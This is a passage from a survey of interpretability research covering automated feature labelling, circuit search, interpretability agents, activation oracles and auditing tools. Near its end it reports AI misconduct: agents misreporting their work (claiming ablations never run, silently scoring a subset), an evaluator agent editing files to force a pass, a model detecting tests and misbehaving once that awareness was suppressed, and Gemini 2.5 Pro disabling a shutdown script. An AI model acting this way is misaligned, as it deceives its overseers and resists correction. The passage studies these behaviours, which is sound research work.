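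Ablation and activation patching can distinguish such cases because they test what the rest of the network does with a representation, but they take much more work to apply across many models than a similarity score. The largest model in the cross-model feature comparisons is Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from 2024 that is far behind today's frontier. Even for that model, the comparisons show only a partly shared arrangement of features and don't test whether the two models use those features in the same way.

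## Automated feature descriptions and automated circuit search

A dictionary of features is of little use until someone works out what the features mean. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million features in use, and a person who spent one minute on each, eight hours a day, would need almost 70 years. Finding circuits by hand is slow too. Wang and colleagues had to trace the 26 attention heads in their GPT-2 small circuit route by route. Researchers have tried to automate both jobs by having a language model describe the features and a program search for the connections that a task depends on.

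### How GPT-4 labelled GPT-2's neurons

Bills and colleagues (2023), in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure, which has three steps:

1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and pick the 20 that activate a neuron most. GPT-4 reads these, with the neuron's activity on each token, and writes a short description.
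2. GPT-4 then simulates the neuron. It gets only the description and some text, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token.
3. The researchers compare the predictions with the neuron's real activity.

The usual score is the correlation between the predicted activity sᵢ and the real activity aᵢ over all tokens i, where s̄ and ā are the averages:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

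A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. The researchers also checked that people preferred the high-scoring descriptions, in case these were descriptions that only GPT-4 could understand.

A stricter score tests whether the description captures what matters to the rest of the network. The researchers replace the neuron's activity with the simulated activity and measure how far GPT-2 XL's predictions move. They then do the same with the neuron held at its average activity μ:

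1 − (average change with simulated activity) / (average change with activity μ)

The score is 1 if the model's predictions stay the same and 0 if the description does no better than the average. This test takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Most neurons scored poorly. Just over 0.5% reached 0.8, and Bills and colleagues say that most of these were not very interesting. They also searched layer 10 for combinations of neurons that GPT-4 could describe. These combinations averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for single neurons in that layer. This fits the idea that single neurons are the wrong unit, although some improvement was inevitable because the search was maximising the score.

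The effect of model size matters more for this debate. Scores rose slowly as the model writing the descriptions got larger, but Atkinson and Feucht report that they fell steeply as the model under study got larger. Whether the approach improves along with AI models, as OpenAI had hoped, depends on which effect is stronger.

### Descriptions put to the test

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. It treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the description covers and on nothing else. On average, the neuron was inactive for 36% of the phrases its description covered, and half of the phrases that activated it fell outside the description. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for Wednesday but not Thursday, and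 also in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

A description can score well despite such errors because the scoring texts rarely include the cases that would expose them. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but the description says "2000 and 2001". If activity is either 10 or 0, the correlation between predicted and actual activity on the four tokens "2000", "2001", "pizza" and "dog" is 0.58. Without "2001", it is 1. The original scores used ten texts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, there is only about a 0.5% chance that the five random texts will include a mention.

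The descriptions did worse when tested by intervention. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the activity they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ranked neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions of them fitted a concept such as verbs or places, then intervened on more and more of the top-ranked neurons. Except on numbers, this had no more effect than intervening on randomly chosen neurons.

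The descriptions missed neurons with much stronger effects. The researchers found these neurons without GPT-4, by ranking neurons on how closely their activity followed the concept. The descriptions' poor result therefore can't be explained just by the concept being spread over too many neurons to respond to this kind of test.

Huang and colleagues partly blame the vagueness of natural language. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. They suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, which would bring automated descriptions closer to the exact algorithms researchers write for toy models.

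### Millions of features

Sparse autoencoders gave the method better units to describe, but also far more of them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for features of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It records each feature's activity over 10 million tokens and shows 40 short examples to Llama 3.1 70B, which writes the description. The researchers estimated that describing a million features this way would cost $200.

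Checking the descriptions costs far more, so much of the work went into cheaper scores. These turn the check into a yes-or-no question. A feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of texts, so telling active texts from inactive ones matters more than predicting exactly how active it is. The researchers also had people rate 81 descriptions:

| Score | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
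|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts activity on each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Judges whether a text activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Measures how similar the text is to the description | about $50 | 0.32 |

Even with detection, checking a description costs about 30 times as much as writing it. Another team also paid more for checking when it used the pipeline on 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B, spending about $5 on the descriptions and $45 on the scores (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, 2025).

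The choice of examples affects the descriptions. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples were short and specific but failed on weaker activity, while those based on the whole range were sometimes too broad to be informative.

Some features are also easier to describe by what they do than by what activates them. One feature in Gemma made the model produce words about reputation, though the texts that activated it had no simple pattern. Paulo and colleagues added a score based on interventions, and found that features with poor fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on it. This answers part of Huang and colleagues' criticism, but a low score on the usual measures can mean either that the description is bad or that it should have described what the feature does instead of what activates it.

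van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, asked whether the scores are stable enough to compare at all. They scored features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B repeatedly, changing one choice in the pipeline at a time, and calculated the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

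An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time. When the researchers changed only the random set of example texts, the ICC for simulation was about zero in both models, and for detection it was below 0.2. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped reliably with the ten in another only when the researchers used fuzzing. But rewording the descriptions lowered fuzzing's ICC to about 0.25, compared with more than 0.8 for simulation and detection. Still, fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' test.

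Average scores changed much less than the scores of individual features. Researchers can therefore draw some conclusions about a dictionary as a whole, but a high score gives them little reason to trust any one label. Safety work often depends on a particular label, such as one that describes a feature as a marker of deception.

### Random networks score well too

Average scores can also fail to distinguish trained models from random ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The random copies should contain no learned features. The researchers described and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

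In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing results for the two overlapped. Scores fell to nearly chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

That control helps explain the result. In an ordinary random network, the word "papers" always enters as the same vector, so it tends to leave a recognisable trace in later layers. An autoencoder can find the trace, and a language model can easily describe it as the word "papers". The mathematics is simplest for a single layer that only multiplies by a matrix W. If its input x is a sparse combination z of directions D, plus noise, then

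x = Dz + noise, and Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

If an input is a sparse combination of a few items with directions D, multiplying it by any matrix W gives a sparse combination of the same items, with new directions WD. Heap and colleagues found in toy data that random networks may also make activity look sparser than it was, but they leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it is the main effect in the Pythia models.

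The descriptions of features in the random networks may well be true; there really is a feature for "papers". But a high average score is not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network learned to compute. The result also doesn't show that autoencoders find only trivial features in trained models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, and some responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The standard scores did not reflect this difference.

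This comparison was more informative on very small models than on larger ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier made it on one-layer models, where the scores separated trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found a clearer gap in Pythia-70M than in Pythia-6.9B.

### Removing connections one at a time

Automated circuit search starts from a behaviour instead of a feature. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treated a model as a graph in which attention heads and MLP layers are the nodes, and an edge carries one component's output to a later one. Their algorithm, ACDC, works as follows:

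1. A researcher chooses a task, pairs of normal and altered prompts, and a threshold τ.
2. Starting near the output, ACDC takes one edge and replaces what it carries with what it would carry on the altered prompt.
3. It measures how much further this moves the model's predictions from those of the full model. If the increase is less than τ, ACDC removes the edge for good.
4. It repeats this for the remaining edges, working back towards the input.

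In a test on how GPT-2 small completes a range of years, ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five types of component in their account. ACDC saves labour, but this test measures its agreement with a human explanation, which could itself be incomplete.

Testing edges one by one also causes errors when a model has redundant components. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, removing the one that ACDC tests first changes nothing, so ACDC discards it and then has to keep the other. The resulting circuit looks complete but omits a component that could produce the answer on its own. GPT-2 small's backup name-mover heads show that such redundancy occurs in practice.

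ACDC automates only the search for a circuit. The researcher still has to design the prompts and work out what each component in the resulting circuit does, a step that Conmy and colleagues left for future work.

### Faster approximations

ACDC needs roughly one run of the model per edge. Attribution patching, the faster alternative that Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery* introduces, estimates the effects of all the edges from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how each internal value affects the output. For each edge, the estimate is

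(activity on the altered prompt − activity on the normal prompt) × gradient,

where the gradient is how fast the output changes as that activity changes. The estimate is exact if the effect follows a straight line, but networks bend. Suppose the output stays at 0 until an activity exceeds 1 and then rises by 1 for each further unit. If the activity goes from 0 to 3, the output rises by 2, but the gradient at the starting point is 0, so the estimate is 0. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over points along the way. Here the gradient is 0 for a third of the distance and 1 for the rest, which gives 3 × ⅔, or 2, the right answer. The refinement needs more runs, though still far fewer than ACDC.

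*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) instead uses gradients to train an adjustable setting between "keep" and "replace" for every edge. It trains all the settings together so that few edges remain and the model's output stays close to the original. On four standard tasks in GPT-2 small, its circuits were consistently more faithful than those from earlier methods. The researchers also ran it on CodeLlama-13B, which is more than 100 times larger, and found one circuit for a reasoning task when prompts give instructions and another when they give examples. The two circuits shared 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and the shared edges alone performed the task better than chance.

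### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, which researchers used to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, combine feature dictionaries with circuit search. The researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of features that each read from one layer and write to later ones. For a given prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed at the values the model computed. The influence of one feature on another is then a product of activity and weights, so a program can calculate every connection and discard the weak ones.

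People do much of the remaining work by reading the examples that most activate each feature, grouping features with similar roles, and testing the resulting explanation by suppressing or boosting features in the original model. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph cannot show why a head attended where it did, which is the central question for an induction head. The substitute model also misses some of the original model's activity, so each graph contains error terms that nobody can interpret.

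A method that succeeds a quarter of the time is useful for discovery, where researchers can publish the cases that work, but it would not be enough for an audit, where someone else chooses the cases.

### Toy networks as an answer key

Researchers first tested these tools against human explanations of GPT-2 small, but those explanations were few and incomplete. In a toy network, researchers can build in a known mechanism and check whether the tools find it.

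Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into transformer weights, so every part of the circuit is known. A researcher writes the program, for example to sort a list or check brackets, in a language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. TracrBench (2024) collected 121 such programs as a test set. The best language model tried managed to write only 57 of 101, and people had to write the others.

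However, most compiled weights are zero, unlike those of an ordinary network. Each variable also generally has its own dimensions, so a tool tested on these weights doesn't have to deal with superposition. InterpBench (2024) addresses this by training networks to implement known circuits. During training, the researchers swap part of the network's activity between two inputs and penalise the network unless its output changes as the intended program's would. They also penalise it if parts outside the intended circuit affect the answer. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary network, and the circuit is still known.

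Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar test of a description tool, in which Singh, Hsu and colleagues built artificial text detectors with known meanings, such as "contains sarcasm". The tool recovered 88% of the meanings, or about 67% under harder conditions. But the texts it searched came from the same collection as the meanings, which probably helped. On a real language model, its scores fell in later layers. Heap and colleagues confirmed that sparse autoencoders can also recover nearly all the true directions in artificial data when their settings are right.

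### From the answer key to larger models

Researchers can still measure a circuit's faithfulness on larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) did so for Pythia models. In those with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size recovered only 2% to 15%. EAP-IG might have done better with larger circuits, but the approximation it uses to reduce computation clearly lost a great deal of accuracy. ACDC's original code did not work on Pythia, so the researchers had to use another version.

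The fast methods did better on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. It includes an InterpBench network and language models of up to 8 billion parameters, and gradient-based methods were among the best at finding circuits. The ranking of the tools therefore seems to depend on the task, the model and the size of circuit researchers ask for.

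Toy networks with planted circuits are smaller than language models, and they have only one way to do their task, whereas a language model may have several. Toy benchmarks are best at catching tools that report nonexistent connections or miss obvious ones, and much weaker at predicting how well a tool will handle backup components or mixed strategies. Future benchmarks could plant both, which would make toy networks more useful even if they didn't resemble frontier models in any other way.

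Some controls don't require known correct answers. Heap and colleagues' comparison with random weights works on any model whose developer is willing to run it, and interventions can show whether a description predicts behaviour. Both matter more as models grow, because testing a label properly costs much more than the fraction of a cent needed to generate a persuasive one.

The methods here have transferred to larger models. Anthropic used automated descriptions on features of Claude 3 Sonnet and attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the largest model in these edge-by-edge circuit searches is CodeLlama-13B. All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far behind today's frontier. Researchers have checked the tools' output against a complete known answer only in toy networks. AI agents that plan their own experiments could take over more of the human work, but their results would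 need the same checks.

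## AI agents that carry out interpretability research

The automated methods described so far follow a fixed procedure, whereas an interpretability agent chooses its own experiments. The agent is a language model that can use tools to study another network, the target. It proposes an explanation of some part of the target, designs and runs a test, and revises the explanation based on the result, repeating this until it settles on an answer or uses up its budget.

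In 2024, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues presented MAIA, an early interpretability agent for explaining neurons in vision networks. According to *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), which builds its own agent on MAIA, the original ran on a version of GPT-4 that could read images. It wrote Python code to call its tools. The version in *AnyBottle* (2026) can fetch the images that most activate a neuron, generate or edit images, and measure the neuron's response to them. It has to conclude after 25 rounds. Suppose the images that most activate a neuron all show dogs wearing collars. A fixed labelling procedure can't show whether the neuron responds to the dog or the collar, but an agent can edit out the collar and measure the response again.

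Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago called interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents in his talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). The experiments need only a model and computing power, whereas an agent working on cell biology would need a laboratory. Toolkits already exist, and an agent can test many of its claims causally, for example by ablation.

### Refining feature descriptions

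In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built a system called InterpAgent and tested it mainly on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features of Google's Gemma 2 models. One agent looks for relevant features. For example, it tests every feature for higher activity on Spanish prompts than on prompts in other languages. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them.

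A second agent improves the features' descriptions. It writes 12 texts that should activate a feature if the current description is right and 12 similar texts that should not. It scores the description on seven measures and rewrites it to fix the weakest results. For example, it changed one feature's description from knowledge of technology and troubleshooting to informal French in that context.

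For each feature, the researchers ranked the original description together with the refined versions from up to four rounds. A refined version came first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini did the refining, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. If all five descriptions were equally good, one of the four refined ones would come first 80% of the time by chance. GPT-4o mini's original descriptions therefore came first more often than expected by chance, and Claude's refined versions came first for 50 of 60 features, compared with 48 expected by chance. The results are somewhat more favorable to the agent if its refined versions are near-copies of one another, since they then amount to fewer than four separate attempts. However, the agent revised its descriptions using the same measures that later ranked them, which favors the refined versions. A fairer test would compare only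 the final description with the original, on new texts.

### Reproducing published circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent the harder job of working out what each component does in a circuit that people had already found. The agent, Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the components and 20 example prompts. In each round, it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses, and chose and ran the next tests. It could see where an attention head attends, patch activations, and use the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into scores for the next token. After an average of about 14 tool calls per component, it grouped the components that seemed to share a role.

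The six circuits came from published studies and ranged from eight heads in GPT-2 small to 64 in LLaMA-7B. GPT-5 matched each of the agent's explanations to a description in the original study. The agent agreed with the human experts fairly often, though not consistently, and so did a one-shot version in which Claude received a fixed batch of results and could not run its own experiments. On this measure, letting the agent choose experiments brought no consistent benefit.

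The researchers then looked at whether agreement with the experts was a good measure, since the experts may sometimes have been wrong. Tigges and colleagues had described one head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, so an agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

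Memorisation of published results is a more serious problem. Without running any experiments, Claude could list the heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing between two names, with the role of each. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. This was easy to overlook because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis and mostly used its own wording. On a task about which box contains which object, Claude did not say it knew the published findings, but it guessed an algorithm similar to the published one.

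To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers corrupted the results on the names task. They mixed each one with a shuffled copy:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

Accuracy fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so the agent was not simply reciting the published answer. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because the real pattern was still visible through the noise or because Claude filled the gaps from memory. This test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

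### A measure that needs no human answer

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a way to grade the agent's groups without consulting the published ones. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model. They swapped the weights that determine where two heads attend, and separately those that determine what the heads copy. The distance between the heads is

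d = ½ (D₁ + D₂),

where D₁ and D₂ measure how far each swap moves the model's predictions. Each head then gets a score of

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance from the other heads in its group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. A head at an average distance of 0.2 from its own group and 0.4 from the nearest other one scores 0.5. A negative score means that the head would fit better elsewhere. The table gives the averages.

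| Task and model | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Two names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automated systems beat random grouping, but they fell well short of the experts on three of the five tasks, including the one on the largest model. The measure takes little compute and does not depend on anyone's memory of the literature. But it scores only the groups, not the explanations, so an agent that sorted the heads perfectly but swapped the descriptions of two groups would lose no points. The published groups for coloured objects also score close to zero, and the score alone can't show whether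 the groups or the measure is at fault.

### Toy circuits with known roles

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) returned to toy networks to avoid published circuits in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They took 84 networks with planted circuits from InterpBench, leaving out its two tasks involving names, and labelled the role of each of the 163 components. One network outputs the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so for c, x, a it should output 0, ½, ⅓. Its MLP layer detects each "x", and an attention head turns this into a running fraction.

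Their agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and some inputs with their outputs. For each component, it records observations, states a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the network, with up to three hypotheses per component. It then assigns each component one of five role tags, describes the role in words, and explains what the whole network does. Two AI judges graded the written answers, and the researchers kept the lower grade. They tried four models as the agent, then used three of them on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers.

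| Model running HyVE | Correct tags | Description score (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Code that ran | Correct roles in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | not tested |

The tags are the easiest part, since 72 of the 163 components share one tag, so always choosing it would score 44%. The description scores are less impressive, and they matter more for understanding how a network works.

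The three stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations, and most failures came during testing. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests often covered only part of the hypothesis. Casper's objection is that coming up with hypotheses is the hard step and testing them is tractable. These agents had more trouble with testing, but their tasks were simple algorithms, for which Casper would expect hypotheses to come easily.

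Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the networks, using the same Claude model. It identified about 77% of the tasks, as many as HyVE did. But it intervened on only 15 of the networks, and for four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. An agent can therefore still guess the answer even though planted circuits prevent it from remembering one. HyVE did better on the role descriptions, which are a better test.

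Gemini identified the most tasks in the toy networks and had the highest description score, but it did worst on Llama-3-8B, where it got seven of the ten roles wrong. It tended to mistake activity that correlated with the answer for its cause. The Llama circuit includes backup heads and several components that look important through the logit lens but have little effect when intervened on. A high toy score can therefore be a poor guide to choosing an agent for a real model, although this is only one circuit and the ranking could change on another.

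### Models that put activations into words

These agents have to interpret numbers and charts. Another approach is to train a language model to read the target model's activations directly and describe them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations. An oracle is a copy of the target with some extra training, and it receives the activations through its first layer (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026). In one demonstration, the target had learned to give clues to the word "tree" without ever saying it, and the oracle revealed the word.

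Agents can use an oracle as one of their tools. In *AuditBench* (2026), an agent looking for a model's hidden behaviour can request an oracle's descriptions of the model's activity on 50 prompts, with five answers for each token. However, an oracle may just work out what text the model was reading and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tests for this by giving the oracle activity from the same tokens in different contexts and checking whether its answers change as they should.

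Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for training questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE with English text in place of the dictionary:

1. One copy of the target model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text description.
2. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation h′.
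3. Training rewards the pair for making h′ close to h.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduce NLAs, a method for turning the activations of Claude models into text. They report that agents with NLAs did better than agents without them on a benchmark where the task is to investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

A description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still contain falsehoods. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), NLAs make false claims about the text the target model was processing, at a rate that does not fall with training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims by extending the method. They also found that performance on all the auditing tests improves at first, but long training can worsen it on some of them.

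*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a more basic objection. Suppose an NLA's description of an activation is that the model believes it is being tested. Researchers can check that the activation changes when they make the prompt look less like a test. But it would also change if it represented only an artificial writing style or benchmark formatting, so the experiment is evidence that the activation differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the model has this belief.

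### Predicting behaviour from a transcript

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether oracles, NLAs and SAEs help an agent understand ordinary behaviour in *Would this change your answer?*. Several of them had helped develop oracles and NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

The researchers first used an agent to find odd responses to prompts, mostly from real users, and investigate them by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 answers. Each complete investigation cost $1 to $2.

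The researchers then gave a second agent the original transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some versions of the agent could also call an oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times.

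None of the tools improved on reading the transcript, for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool.

The tools changed the agent's predictions, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the thing the edit would change, but didn't connect them. Among claims that were true, the NLA stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. In earlier auditing tests, researchers had trained a secret into the model, so an agent could look for a concept that was unrelated to the conversation. But the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, which the agent can already read.

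The test did not let the agent steer the target or patch its activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. The results are therefore not evidence against the interventions that circuit research relies on. The test also covers only behaviour whose cause someone can isolate by editing a prompt, and interpretability is most valuable where nobody can do this. Karvonen and colleagues accept this but argue that failure on the easier cases is a bad sign for the harder ones. That seems right, though the agent may have had less to gain from the tools when the transcript was so informative.

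Defenders of such tools often say they are useful for suggesting hypotheses, even if their output is unreliable. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which NLAs had suggested hypotheses. In one, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the NLA's output suggested that the cause was faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. A correct guess still needs confirming, so the NLAs may have been useful, but these cases do not show that they revealed anything an outsider would have missed.

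Anthropic uses interpretability tools on its most capable models. As Karvonen and colleagues note, the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 describe using them to investigate whether a model recognised a test without saying so, or was reasoning about its grader. Nobody has an independent answer to check the findings against, and Anthropic mostly hedges them. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and is close to today's frontier, so Anthropic has used these methods on far larger models than LLaMA-7B and Llama-3-8B, the largest in the two circuit-agent studies. It is unknown how reliable the methods are on those larger models.

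### Checking the agents' claims

Tan said in the same 2025 talk that reviewing and trusting agents' work had replaced running experiments as the main bottleneck. General coding agents such as Claude Code could already search for a circuit when told to. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes the company's several months of experience with agents and where they still fell short. Goodfire also released a tool for running experiments in notebooks.

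Tan's group used that tool to build a second agent that checks research. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe this system, MechEvalAgent. It reads a project's plan, report, code and data, then evaluates three things:

- coherence, i.e. whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions
- reproducibility, by running the code and repeating the experiments
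- generalisability, by testing the findings on new data or another model.

The researchers applied it to 30 interpretability projects. Agents produced 20 of them, half replicating published work and half pursuing open questions, and people wrote the other ten. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. These totals include minor faults, such as coding errors that an agent fixed a few steps later, and they count any failure that appeared in at least one of three runs.

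Some of the faults were serious. In one replication of the GPT-2 names circuit, the agent reported that the evidence strongly supported the published hypothesis, but the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, so it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. In another project, an agent calculated its main score on only the first 20 examples without saying so. Tan gave similar examples in his talk, including agents that claimed to have done ablations when their code contained none.

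When human experts used the same checklists, they agreed with MechEvalAgent more than 80% of the time. They agreed with versions that could not run the code only about 45% of the time on average, so a plausible report is weak evidence that the work is sound. The experts took 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for the agents' projects and about an hour for the others. It caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found and reported 51 more. In one of the 20 it missed, an agent had presented a neuron's effect on a single translation task as its average effect over all the tasks.

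MechEvalAgent has some of the faults it is meant to catch. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, against its instructions, and the researchers had to restrict its access. The human check was also limited, since each project had only one expert reviewer and all three reviewers had co-written the paper. If the 51 extra failures are real, the reviewers missed more than a third of all the failures found, so agreement with them is a weak standard. Tan said in 2025 that his group did not know how to evaluate an agent of this kind.

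## How research groups have redirected their work

In 2025, two of the best-known interpretability teams went in opposite directions. Google DeepMind's team stopped trying to explain whole networks and turned to safety problems in current models. Researchers at OpenAI still aimed to explain whole networks, and began training small language models that are easier to explain.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

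Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, announced the team's new approach. Its eight authors include Nanda and Chughtai, who had argued in 2023 that the field should change course if universality failed. The post's main reasons for the change were different. The team was disappointed by how little attempts at complete explanation, including its own, had achieved. Existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models reasoning at length and using tools. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things that researchers could previously only imagine, such as recognising tests. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would help if artificial general intelligence arrives in two to five years.

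The post does not rule out complete explanation in the long run. Nanda sounded more pessimistic in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, whose summary describes the most ambitious version of the field as "probably dead".

The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but largely because it had become better at recognising them. Nanda described the remedy the next day in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activity on a prompt about being in a test with its activity on one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity during the tests, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The subtraction itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour. The DeepMind team doubts it did, but says researchers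 need to check for such side effects.

This work did not require finding a circuit. The team wants more projects like it that start from a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. These projects measure progress on a proxy task, a related problem that researchers can study in a current model. But a proxy can be misleading. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss a model that deceives more carefully.

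Google DeepMind also recommends trying the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script meant to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They did not examine the model's internals, partly because doing so takes a lot of resources with a frontier model, even for its developer. They accept that much of this work is no longer mechanistic interpretability.

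### Curiosity and basic research

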